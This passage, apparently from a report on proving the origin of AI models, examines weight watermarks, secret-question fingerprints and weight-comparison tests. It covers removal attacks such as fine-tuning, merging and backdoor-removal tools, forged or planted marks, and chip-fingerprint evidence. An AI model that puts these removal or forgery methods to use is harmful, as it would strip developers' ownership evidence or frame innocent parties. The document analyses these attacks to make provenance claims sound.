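Researchers who propose a watermark usually also choose the attacks on it. Some of the attacks behind *SEAL*'s low error rate were mild. Dai and colleagues quantised the marked model to 8 bits, although many people use 4. They merged it only with its own fine-tuned version, which had started with the same mark, and gave the marked model 70 per cent of the weight. *OpenMarkX* used a much harsher test, merging its marked model with the unmarked original.

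Dai and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew their method and which layers carried the message, and who fine-tuned only those layers. White-box detection still made no errors, and black-box detection got at most two of 64 bits wrong. This result is useful, but the attacker tried only fine-tuning.

Song and colleagues tried two published techniques for removing hidden behaviours. One had little effect. The other badly weakened the model's responses to secret prompts but also damaged its ordinary answers, and both recovered together when the attacker repaired the model with normal training. In a separate test, training the model on deliberately distorted inputs lowered the quality of both kinds of answer. For example, when asked in the secret vocabulary how two kinds of phone differ, the model replied that the sum of two numbers was 10. Song and colleagues leave open whether a method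 designed specifically to remove their mark could do so without spoiling the model.

Attacks designed for a particular mark can defeat it completely. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) examined ten methods for recognising a model through its answers, most of which use secret questions. They argue that earlier tests had mostly covered ordinary changes. Their attacker runs the model as a service and knows the published method but not the developer's secrets. For eight of the methods, every secret question failed to identify the model, and for the other two, 94 and 65 per cent failed, while the model remained useful to customers. One of the eight methods was Nasery's own earlier work.

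These attacks interfere with the model's inputs or outputs, so they can defeat black-box detection without erasing anything from the weights. If a court later obtained the model file, an examiner could query it without that interference and might find the secret answers intact.

The 1 per cent error rate in *SEAL* and the 37 per cent detection rate in *OpenMarkX* don't show which method is better, because they measure different things. The *SEAL* figure is the share of wrong bits in messages that an examiner reads using the model's internal numbers or word scores, while the *OpenMarkX* figure is the share of short passages of text in which the mark was detected. The tests also involved different changes to the models. A fair comparison would put both marks in the same model, make the same changes to it, and have people with no stake in either method attack them.

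### Can a developer prove that nobody can remove a mark?

Some researchers have tried to replace such tests with mathematical guarantees. The simplest guarantee limits how far fine-tuning can move the weights. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) analyses a mark for models that control robots. Suppose no training step has a gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights, larger than *G*, and the step sizes add up to no more than *S*. The weights then move a distance of at most *GS*. If moving the weights by one unit changes the detector's score by at most *L*, the total change satisfies

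change in score ≤ *LGS*

The mark survives if its score before fine-tuning was more than *LGS* above the detector's threshold. This result covers moderate fine-tuning by someone who is not trying to defeat the detector. It does not protect against someone who trains for longer, because *S* grows with every step and raises the margin the mark needs.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, prove something much stronger. They define a mark as unremovable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of producing an unmarked model of acceptable quality. Their mark is in *b*, the list of additional weights in the last step of a language model, which has one entry for each token. The developer adds a secret random number Δ<sub>*i*</sub> to each entry. To check a suspect list *c*, the examiner computes

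score = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*c<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*)Δ<sub>*i*</sub>

If the secret numbers have a typical size of ε and there are *n* tokens, an unaltered copy scores about ε²*n*. If an attacker adds random noise as large as the mark, some of it raises the score and some lowers it, so the score typically changes by only ε²√*n*. With 50,000 tokens, the mark contributes about 50,000ε² and the noise about 224ε². To cancel the mark efficiently, the attacker would have to move every entry in the opposite direction to its secret number. Without knowing those numbers, the attacker has to make random changes far larger than the mark, which spoils the model.

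Christ and colleagues saw this trade-off in experiments on OPT-6.7B, an older open language model, though it was weaker than the theory suggests. Their detector had only paragraphs of text to examine. After they added noise as large as the mark, the detector still recognised more than 80 per cent of responses from models with stronger marks. Noise twice as large as the strongest mark reduced the quality of the text to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for the unmarked model. Even then, the detector recognised at least half of the responses.

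The proof assumes that the attacker is uncertain about the original weights and that the marked values are the attacker's best guess at them. It also assumes that the attacker can't train an equally good model from scratch, since anyone who could do that could produce unmarked text. For detection from text, the proof covers only attackers who alter *b*. Christ and colleagues argue informally that other attacks would not help, but leave the proof to later work.

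Open weights undermine the first assumption. Many open models have no *b*, so an attacker who finds one can infer that every original entry was zero, and Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that this mark is not durable in current models. The same problem arises if the unmarked model is already public. A model that has never been public, such as Alder's, fits the assumption better. The theorem still holds, but it does not apply to an attacker who knows what the original looked like.

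*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains why experiments cannot prove that a watermark will survive changes to the model. It asks whether any model up to a given size behaves exactly like the original on all ordinary inputs but gets at least one secret question wrong. Answering "no" requires ruling out every possible replacement model, and a failed attack rules out only the one the attacker produced. The paper recommends that anyone who relies on a watermark to prove a model's origin state openly that they are assuming the answer is "no".

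The formal question differs from the one a court would face. A detector like Adi's could tolerate one wrong answer out of 100, so a single failure would not remove the mark in practice. But a thief would accept a model that was almost as good as the original. An expert can tell a court that a mark survived certain attacks by certain people, but would mislead the court by calling the mark "unremovable" without listing the assumptions.

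### What a missing mark means

The *OpenMarkX* results let us roughly calculate how much a missing mark should count. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a finding if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a 200-token message came from Alder's model, and the detector, set to a false positive rate of 5 per cent, finds no mark.

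If nobody had altered Alder's model, the detector would find no mark in only 1 per cent of the model's passages and in 95 per cent of passages from elsewhere, so finding no mark would be 95 times as probable if the message came from elsewhere. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, the detector would find no mark in 63 per cent of the model's passages, and that result would be only about 1.5 times as probable if the message came from elsewhere. Finding the mark would be stronger evidence, because it would be 7.4 times as probable if the message came from Alder's model.

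How much a missing mark proves depends on what has been done to the model, which the court often won't know. If Elm's records show that it never fine-tuned or merged the model, a missing durable mark is good evidence that the model isn't Alder's. If the records show months of fine-tuning, a missing text mark means little. A missing white-box mark would be stronger evidence if the mark had survived similar fine-tuning in tests, but distillation or deliberate removal could still explain its absence.

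If Alder doesn't find a mark, it needs other evidence to argue that someone removed it. Otherwise, Alder could treat a mark as proof of copying and a missing mark as proof of a cover-up, and no result could help Elm.

Evidence of removal could include messages between engineers, a record of running removal software, or damage concentrated in the few places where the mark used to be. But to show that Elm removed the mark, Alder must first show that Elm's model once carried it, which is what the mark was supposed to prove. Alder could show this with a surviving fragment of the mark, an earlier copy of Elm's file, or a strong resemblance, not deliberately planted, between the rest of the two models' weights. Proof of removal would then add little to the case that Elm's model came from Alder's, but it could be valuable evidence that Elm knew it had no right to the model.

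Even someone who deliberately cleans a model may be innocent. A secret question with a fixed answer is technically a backdoor, the kind of hidden behaviour that attackers also plant in models. A careful company might run a backdoor-removal tool on any model it downloads, and could destroy Alder's mark without having heard of Alder. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) recommends testing watermarks against such tools.

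That excuse is weaker if the mark was easy to see. *On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers* (2026) examines marks in weights that scale the signals inside image classifiers. These weights usually stay positive in unmarked networks, but two of the marking methods made some of them negative, which anyone who plotted them could notice. An engineer who examined the plot and then altered only those weights would struggle to claim ignorance. But a visible mark is easier to target, so a developer would be unwise to choose one just to make removal look more suspicious.

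The timing of the removal also matters. In US federal civil cases, a court can presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party had a duty to preserve the information and intended to keep the other side from using it in the litigation. Alder could ask for that presumption if Elm erased the mark after Alder threatened to sue. If Elm erased it a year earlier, when nobody expected a lawsuit, the erasure would be at most circumstantial evidence of what Elm knew, though separate bans on removing ownership information might also apply.

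A missing mark also doesn't show who removed it. Someone who leaked Cedar's copy might strip out the recipient mark before uploading the file, and everyone who downloaded it would then have a model from which the mark was noticeably missing. The police could find such a model on the scammer's server, but the scammer might never have known the mark existed.

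## Can a mark be forged, and how can a developer show that it came first?

If Alder's expert finds the mark in Elm's weights, Elm can object that Alder made up the key after seeing the weights. Engineers who watermarked photographs faced the same objection in the 1990s, and some of their answers also work for AI models.

### Keys made to fit

*Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997) showed that without a standard marking procedure, anyone can claim to own any watermarked image. Suppose Alice adds a faint pattern *A* to her photograph *O* and publishes the result, *P* = *O* + *A*. Bob invents a pattern *B*, subtracts it from *P* and calls the result, *P* − *B*, his original. *P* is now Bob's supposed original plus his pattern, just as it is Alice's original plus hers.

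A judge might look for each person's pattern in the other's original, since a true original should not contain a copyist's mark. Bob's claimed original contains *A*, because he made it from Alice's marked picture. But Alice's original also seems to contain *B*, because *O* = (*P* − *B*) + *B* − *A*, where *O* is her original, *P* is her marked picture and *P* − *B* is Bob's claimed original. *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith, 2003) calls this an inversion attack and points out that the judge cannot tell which mark came first.

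Forging is even simpler with a weight watermark like Uchida's, because its detector doesn't need an original. In the earlier example, the weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 and the key row 1, 0.4, −2 gave a sum of −0.2, which reads as 0. A forger who wants it to read as 1 can leave the weights alone and change the last number in the key row from −2 to 1, which raises the sum to 0.1. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* describes how to forge a whole message by running the marking procedure in reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the key until it gives the chosen message. Keys fitted this way matched every bit on two earlier methods, including Uchida's.

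A fitted key might look odd to an expert, but a forger can also make a key from random numbers. A random row gives the wanted bit about half the time, so the forger needs about two tries for each bit, or 128 rows for a 64-bit message. By keeping only the rows that work, the forger gets a key that matches all 64 bits, although every number in it came from a random generator. The usual one in 18.4 quintillion chance of a coincidental match doesn't apply to this key, because the forger selected it to match.

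### Forging in advance

Alder can rule out this kind of fitting with a commitment. Alder puts the key, the mark and the model through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of digits, and a time-stamping service dates the string. The string doesn't reveal the key, and nobody can feasibly find a different key that gives the same string. If the string was dated before Elm's model existed, Alder could not have fitted the key to Elm's weights.

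A dated commitment is not enough for marks that rely on secret questions. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 16 methods for deciding whether one model was copied from another and attacked six of them. The attacks assumed that the accuser had to fix all its evidence before the suspect model existed and knew nothing about its design.

Their attack uses adversarial examples, which are pictures with slight changes that make a model misclassify them. The same changes often work on other models trained for the same task. In Adi's method, the developer is supposed to draw the labels for its secret pictures at random. A dishonest developer could instead take a picture of a dog, adjust the pixels until its own model labels it "cat", and register the picture with that label. An unrelated model will often make the same mistake and so appear to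 carry the developer's mark.

Liu and colleagues registered 100 such pictures for each test. The table shows how an innocent model scored when its design and training data both differed from the accuser's. The number in brackets is the score needed for a match, which they set halfway between the scores of unrelated models and real copies.

| Method attacked | Small pictures | Larger photographs | Amazon's face-analysis service |
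|---|---|---|---|
| Secret images with random labels (Adi) | 94 (29) | 73 (24) | 68 (42) |
| Secret images tied closely to ordinary training data | 69 (33) | 88 (38) | 68 (3) |
| Secret images made to look ordinary | 94 (62) | 73 (65) | 68 (56) |
| Wrong answers given to a few customer queries | 69 (39) | 88 (43) | 68 (26) |
| Images that only copies should misclassify | 94 (58) | 73 (30) | 68 (29) |
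| Signs of training on the accuser's data | 100 (81) | 100 (70) | 100 (14) |

The first four methods use planted marks and the last two use intrinsic traces. The scores are percentages of images, except in the last row, which uses a statistical measure on a similar scale. Every false claim in the table succeeded. Most also succeeded when Liu and colleagues raised the threshold to the lowest score that a real copy achieved. Making the images took less than 20 minutes once the accuser had trained its own models. An accuser's model with 75 per cent accuracy was enough to implicate a victim's model with 86 per cent accuracy.

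These were all image models, and the accuser had training data similar to the victim's. Such data might be hard to get for a specialised model. Language models need a different attack, but the weakness is similar. If a developer is allowed to choose both the questions and the answers, it can choose answers that many models would give anyway.

The experiments did not cover marks written into weights, which Liu and colleagues set aside as too easy to remove. Those marks have an advantage here, because similarities between two independently trained models don't help a randomly drawn key match. But a dishonest accuser could download a popular open model, fit a key to its weights and date the record. Many models that others later fine-tuned from it would probably match too, because such marks tend to survive fine-tuning. An expert could expose the trick by running the test on the open model itself.

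Similar checks work against adversarial pictures. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several unrelated models and reject any secret images that also implicate those models. Their small classifiers each took 11 to 68 minutes to train, but training several large language models for a lawsuit would be impractical. An expert would have to use other developers' models instead, which a dishonest accuser could also study in advance.

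Elm could instead train its model to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this cut the false score from 94 to 33 per cent, still just above the 29 per cent needed for a match under Adi's method. It also lowered the model's accuracy by about three percentage points, and such training takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training. It would be unreasonable to expect every developer to do this to protect itself from false accusations.

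### Taking away the choice

A better approach is to give the accuser less to choose. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* proposes a method in which the developer hashes a random key to produce a 256-bit message. The message also determines which weights will carry it. The developer writes it repeatedly along a list of the model's weights, keeps each weight that falls beside a 1, and drops the rest from the list. After four rounds, about a sixteenth of the weights remain, and the developer trains the model so that averages of these weights give the message.

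If a forger changes one number in the key, the hash changes unpredictably, and so do the message and the weights that carry it. So the forger can't improve the match a little at a time or settle one bit before moving to the next.

Hashing the key would not be enough if the forger could still choose the weights. The forger could write a very simple key that reads the sign of each weight as a bit, hash that key, and then pick weights whose signs match the bits of the hash. Both the key and the message would then pass inspection.

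A forger can still try one whole key after another, so a threshold strict enough to rule out coincidence may be far too lenient to stop a deliberate search. Adelsbach and colleagues warned in 2003 that hashing does not protect a watermark from such a search if its detector gives false alarms too often. With a 64-bit message and a threshold of 56 matching bits, about one random key in 3.6 billion would succeed, and rented computers could search that many. The hashed method requires at least 227 of 256 bits to match, which a random key would achieve less than once in 2<sup>128</sup> tries, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros.

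The method's forgery test used only ten random false keys, which matched about 49 per cent of the bits. The case for the method's security therefore depends on the calculation, which assumes that the hash behaves like a random draw. The detector checks that the message is the hash of the key, but not that the developer drew the key at random. The experiments used image classifiers and two small, old language models.

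An independent registry could remove the remaining choice by taking part in the draw. Alder would first commit to a secret number. The registry would then supply a random number, and a published program would combine the two into a key. Alder would get only one draw because it couldn't predict the registry's number, and the registry would never learn the key because Alder's number would stay secret. For secret questions, Alder could submit the questions and let the registry draw the answers. An unrelated classifier would then match those answers only by luck, no matter which pictures Alder chose.

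Adelsbach and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for images, in which a mark counts only if it contains a trusted party's digital signature. They proved that an outsider can't forge such a mark without forging the signature. But someone who can request unlimited signatures can keep asking until one of the marks happens to fit. To prevent this, they suggested that the trusted party keep a database and refuse to sign for anything similar to an earlier submission. That would be awkward for AI developers, who often release many versions of the same model.

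A thief could also change the stolen weights to add a second mark. In one experiment with the hashed method, the thief's training gave the new mark 1,000 times the emphasis the owner had given the original. The original remained fully readable, whereas only 54 per cent of the bits in a mark made by Uchida's method were read correctly, which is close to chance. The new mark was readable too, so a judge would find both. The owner could then produce an earlier version of the model that contained only its own mark, which the thief could not do.

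### Planting someone else's mark

A false accuser wants to claim another developer's model as their own. When a model has done harm, someone might instead want to make it look as if another developer built it. In the invented case, the scammer could plant Alder's mark in an unrelated model so that the police investigate Alder and its customers.

This also has a precedent in photography. *Watermark copy attack* (Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel, 2000) describes how to estimate an image's watermark by filtering the image, then adapt the estimate and add it to another picture. The attack required neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark worked, and it succeeded against commercial products.

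A model's weights are harder to filter, because nobody knows what they should look like without the mark. But someone who has both marked and unmarked versions of a model can subtract the unmarked weights from the marked ones and try adding the difference to another model with the same layout. Anyone who has the key can write the mark into a model just as Alder did. If the mark is a set of secret questions, anyone who learns them can train another model to give the same answers.

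Framing Cedar would be easier still, because anyone who obtained its copy, or a duplicate at Alder, could upload the file. The mark would be genuine, so no test of it could show that someone other than Cedar had uploaded the file.

Commitments and hashed keys don't prevent framing, because the planted mark is really Alder's and its record is really old. Alder's best protection is to keep the key secret. If the key leaks, Alder can compare the rest of the suspect model with its own model. If the two are nothing alike apart from the mark, that would suggest someone had planted it.

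A digital signature would be much harder to plant, since only Alder could produce one. But an ordinary signature covers an exact file and stops matching if even one weight changes. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes the same trade-off for text, images and audio. Signed labels attached to a file are the only current method that guarantees nobody else can forge its origin, but watermarks survive changes better.

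| Threat | Does an earlier commitment help? | Does a random draw by a fixed rule help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a key to a finished model | Yes, if it predates the model and any public model behind it | Yes | A limit on the number of keys |
| Choosing secret questions that unrelated models also "pass" | No | Yes, if someone else draws the answers | Testing unrelated models |
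| Adding a second mark to a stolen model | Yes | No | An earlier copy without the second mark |
| Planting a developer's mark in an unrelated model | No | No | A secret key, and a comparison of the other weights |
| Leaking another customer's copy | No | No | Access records, and few duplicates |

### Making a claim credible

Alder should generate the key with the registry's help before it marks the model. The registry must count every request, or Alder could start again whenever it disliked the result. The program that creates the key should be public so that other experts can look for mistakes. For example, a faulty random number generator could produce keys that a thief could guess and use to remove the mark.

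After marking the model and before any copy leaves the company, Alder should commit to the finished file, the key, the mark, the detector and the threshold. If it committed only to the key, it could later choose the part of the model or the threshold that gave the best match. It must also keep the exact file, because even a slightly different version would give a different hash. In 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a time-stamped commitment. Committing after a leak can't fix this, because a thief may already have a dated record of the same weights.

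The developer should then deposit the record with an outside registry. The same kind of deposit would help Alder answer a licensee who accused it of inventing the mark. Adelsbach and Sadeghi, in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works*, favour a time-stamping service that links its records. Each new certificate depends on earlier ones, so the service can't easily insert a backdated entry. Linking does not stop a developer from depositing thousands of keys and later revealing only the one that fits. If a match required only 44 of 64 bits, about 540 keys would produce, on average, one match with any given model by chance. The registry should therefore list every entry under the depositor's name.

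An early date also doesn't prove authorship. If Alder and Elm both claim a model, the registry can show whose record is older, but both may have taken the model from a third developer. Adelsbach and Sadeghi call this the conclusiveness problem. The loser could refuse to pay compensation by arguing that the winner had cheated too. Training records would help Alder more than another watermark.

Alder should log the recipient mark and file hash of the copy it gives each customer. Cedar should sign for the hash of the file it receives, which would immediately expose a mix-up with Dogwood's. If an unaltered copy later appears online, the hash is enough to identify it, and the mark matters only if someone has changed the file. An outside company could prepare the copies and delete its own duplicates, to answer the suspicion that Alder leaked Cedar's copy itself, but that company would need to handle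 the unmarked model, which gives thieves another target.

In a dispute, a neutral expert should run the test with the threshold that Alder registered. The expert could receive Elm's file among several unrelated models, without knowing which was which, and try many random keys alongside Alder's. If the random keys or unrelated models also produced matches, the test would be unreliable. Alder's staff may need to explain the software, but they should not choose the comparison models or decide which results to report.

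In *ClearStamp*, Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko let people judge the mark by eye. They run a marked image classifier backwards to produce a picture, such as a stamp with the owner's name. They argue that a person can still recognise a partly erased stamp that a fixed threshold would reject. A picture would also be easier to explain to a judge than a list of bits. But people see patterns in noise, especially when told what to look for, so an expert should measure how often viewers think they see the stamp in unmarked models.

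### Keeping the key after a trial

The key must remain usable for years, since a leaked model may turn up long after the engineers who marked it have left. Alder could lose the key by accident, or deliberately if a match would show that a harmful model was its own. An outside custodian could keep a copy, though a break-in there might expose the keys of many developers. Alder could reduce that risk by splitting the key among three custodians so that any two could reconstruct it.

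Disclosing the key in court also puts the watermark at risk. Adelsbach and Sadeghi note that someone who receives everything needed to detect an ordinary watermark can also use it to make unmarked versions. Elm's experts have good reason to ask for the key, because they need to check how Alder produced it. But if the key leaks, thieves can remove the mark from other copies, and anyone can plant the mark in an unrelated model.

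A court can restrict access to the key to named experts. Alder could also put several independent marks in the model and reveal one at a time, as Adi's team suggested for secret images. However, each extra mark may slightly damage the model and gives an attacker more to find.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure in which Alder would show that the committed key finds the mark without revealing the key or the mark. In 2003 they knew of only one watermark detection method that met their full definition. Uchida's detector should suit such a proof fairly well, because it only adds up products and checks whether each sum is positive or negative. Elm might still object that it could not inspect the key for evidence of fitting. That objection would be weaker if the proof also showed that Alder had generated the key by the registry's rule.

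If the key becomes public, the registry should record the date. A match in a file that the police seized before that date would keep most of its value as evidence, but one in a file that first appeared afterwards would be much weaker, because anyone could have planted the mark.

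## What do weights reveal without a planted mark, and have courts accepted such comparisons?

Alder can also test Elm's file without a key by comparing it with Alder's own model. If Elm started from Alder's weights, the two files should resemble each other across billions of numbers, far more than any watermark occupies. Meishe's case against ByteDance rested on a similarly broad comparison, but of code rather than weights. Comparing weights needs no preparation, so it also works for models that nobody marked.

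### Comparing weights that someone has rearranged

The simplest approach is to compare each weight in one model with its counterpart in the other. This works well on an ordinary fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. But a thief can rearrange the weights without changing the model's behaviour.

A typical layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units. Each does a small calculation, and the next step adds up their results. The order of the additions doesn't matter, so a thief can renumber the units and reorder the next table of weights to match without changing the model's answers. Weight 5,000 in the stolen copy then no longer corresponds to weight 5,000 in the original.

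A thief can also rescale the weights. Language models calculate how much one token should influence another by multiplying numbers from two tables. Doubling the first table and halving the second changes every weight in both, but the products stay the same, just as 3 × 4 equals 6 × 2.

HuRef, a method that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, compares products of such tables instead of the tables themselves. It combines these products with the lists of numbers that represent particular tokens, and the results don't change when someone rearranges the weights in these ways. HuRef then turns the results into a picture so that a person can see whether two models look related.

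The examiner has to choose the tokens, and *SELF* (2025) shows how a dishonest examiner could exploit that choice. The researchers searched for tokens that would make an unrelated model, Qwen1.5-7B, resemble Llama2-7B. With those tokens, both the underlying numbers and the pictures became very similar, although nobody had altered either model. This is the same trick as fitting a key to a finished model, and it has the same remedy, which is to fix the tokens by a public rule before anyone sees the suspect file.

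Other methods use only the weights. *SELF* relies partly on singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. For example, a table that triples the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone has singular values of 3 and 1. Swapping its rows changes the order of the results but not the singular values. GhostSpec, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, compares lists of these values, called spectra, layer by layer.

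However, different tables can have the same spectrum, because a spectrum is a summary. Two developers who use similar designs and training settings might get similar spectra without any copying, so an examiner needs to know how similar the spectra of unrelated models usually are.

Published tests are encouraging but small. *AWM* (2025) compares weight tables and perfectly separated related from unrelated models in 150 pairs. It reports detecting every related pair at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but the test was too small to confirm that rate. Even if all 150 pairs had been unrelated and none had been falsely matched, the actual rate could still be about 2 per cent. Some of the pairs were related, so the uncertainty is greater than that.

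### A test with exact probabilities

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate the chance of a coincidence without a large sample of unrelated models. The method uses the fact that the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary.

Before training, software sets a model's weights to random numbers, so unit 12 in Alder's model is no more likely to resemble unit 12 in a separately trained model than unit 700 in that model. But if Elm fine-tunes Alder's model, unit 12 keeps its position and still resembles the original. The test therefore checks whether units with the same number in two models are more alike than they would be if one model's units were shuffled.

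The examiner first measures the similarity between the two models. Then the examiner randomly renumbers the units in Alder's model, measures again, and repeats this *T* times. Leaving aside the treatment of ties, the result is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (*T* + 1)

This p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the two models started from independent random weights. If none of 999 shuffles matches the real score, *p* is 0.001. A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version.

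The faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering:

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between the two numbers in each pair. If every unit pairs with the unit of the same number, *r* is 1. If there are five units and two neighbours have swapped places, *r* is 0.9. In a layer of 11,000 units, even an *r* of 0.1 would occur by chance less than once in a trillion trillion tries.

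These probabilities are exact only if at least one of the models was trained in a way that treated all hidden units alike. Standard methods do this, but a method that adjusted low-numbered units faster than high-numbered ones would not. Alder can show from its own records that its training met this condition, so it doesn't need to know how Elm trained its model. This is very useful when Elm is unlikely to cooperate.

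Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 open models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. It produced extremely small p-values for all 69 pairs with a common origin, out of 210 pairs in total. One of the models, Llemma, had received further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used to train Llama 2. The watermark tests involved far less training, and 1,500 steps were enough to hide most of a text mark.

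The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024, descends from Llama 2-70B. The test traced the leaked file to Meta's weights, even though Mistral made the version that leaked. Similarly, if Alder had built its own model from Llama 2, a match between Alder's and Elm's models might mean only that both had started from the same public file.

Under this test, two models count as independent if their training started from separately randomized weights, even if their developers used the same data or trained one model on the other's answers. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out that Elm distilled Alder's model.

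Elm could defeat the test by renumbering the units after fine-tuning. That would hide a real relationship but not create a false one, so a small p-value remains good evidence. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that matches corresponding units before comparing them, and it also works on models with different designs. They used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The test still detected a relationship after they retrained whole layers from scratch, and it withstood some rearrangements that defeated HuRef.

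The second test has no mathematical guarantee. Its results behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs, spreading fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and were almost zero for every related pair. But 141 pairs are too few to show whether a one-in-a-million result is that rare among unrelated models, especially as the same models recur in many of the pairs. An expert could truthfully say that no unrelated pair had scored like Elm's, but couldn't give an exact probability.

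### The dispute over Pangu Pro

A public dispute in July 2025 shows what can go wrong when accusers use a less rigorous statistic. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. They alleged that Huawei used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by reusing its weights. The paper lists six names and no affiliation beyond "Honest AGI Community".

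Their method uses four tables of weights in each layer, which together control how tokens influence one another. They calculated each table's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its weights vary. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves for each model. They then measured how closely two models' curves matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Pangu and Qwen scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four tables, averaging 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models with a known history. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1-70B had almost the same curves as the original, and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from an earlier Qwen model still resembled its parent.

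Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu on another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had complied with the licences. Borrowed code would not by itself explain matching weights, because code and weights are separate files, but two developers using similar code and settings could train models with similar curves.

Critics of the paper objected that its statistic can be high for models with no common ancestor. This is a reasonable concern. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and they aren't independent because neighbouring layers tend to be alike. Any two smooth curves that rise together will also correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 1 to 48 and their squares have a correlation of about 0.97.

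Yoon and colleagues also calculated p-values, but the usual p-value for a correlation tests whether the true correlation is zero, which is the wrong comparison here. Qwen-2.5 14B has 48 layers. If the layers were independent, a correlation of 0.5 would have a p-value of about 0.0003. But 0.5 was an ordinary score among the twelve models, so a p-value that small would not distinguish a copy from an unrelated model.

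A better comparison is with the other pairs. The Pangu–Qwen score was unusually high among the 66 pairs formed by the twelve models, but scores within the Qwen family alone ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The statistic did detect real descendants among models with known histories, but a sample this small can't establish how often unrelated models with similar designs would reach 0.927. The paper calls the probability of a coincidence "extremely low" without calculating it.

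The 0.927 figure therefore justified an investigation but was poor proof of copying. Both companies had published their weights, so outside experts could compare individual hidden units, where matches are much harder to attribute to chance. Even proof that Huawei's model descended from Qwen-2.5 14B would not have shown theft, because Alibaba had released Qwen-2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone build on the model if they keep certain notices. Like the dispute over Llama3-V, this one was mainly about credit and whether Huawei had described its work honestly.

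### Traces of the chips that created a model

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that the weights of six open models from four Chinese companies contain faint patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, describes Unemployment Labs as a nonprofit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

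The method depends on how software generates a model's random starting values. A number called the seed determines these values, so they are not truly random. The chip divides the work among many parallel threads, each of which produces its own sequence of values. With four threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 5 and 9 in a table, while with five it fills 1, 6 and 11. The same seed therefore puts the same values in different places on chips that use different numbers of threads.

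| Chips | Processing units | Threads | Models that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100 SXM, H200, H800) | 132 | 270,336 | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Ling-3.0-flash |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 148 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | 152 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

Training changes most of a model's starting values, but the changed weights remain weakly related to them. Some values survive almost intact, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in the training data. Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout, chose the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern, and tested it on weights that the search had not used.

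With so many attempts, some combinations will match fairly well by luck. Unemployment Labs expected the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations). The higher the number, the less likely it is that luck produced the match. The best results for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test in the report reached 20, so coincidence is not a serious explanation.

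The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips. This is useful support, though a method wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8 per cent of the time. The tests on actual chips are more persuasive. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reports that a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 whole rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly, while a Hopper H100 did not. DePue also reproduced Kimi K3's pattern on a rented GB200.

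An AMD MI300X chip configured in an unusual way could produce the same layouts. To test this possibility, the researchers checked 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results. Owen reports that 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. The same check was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs has not ruled out AMD for those, but considers it very unlikely because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster this way.

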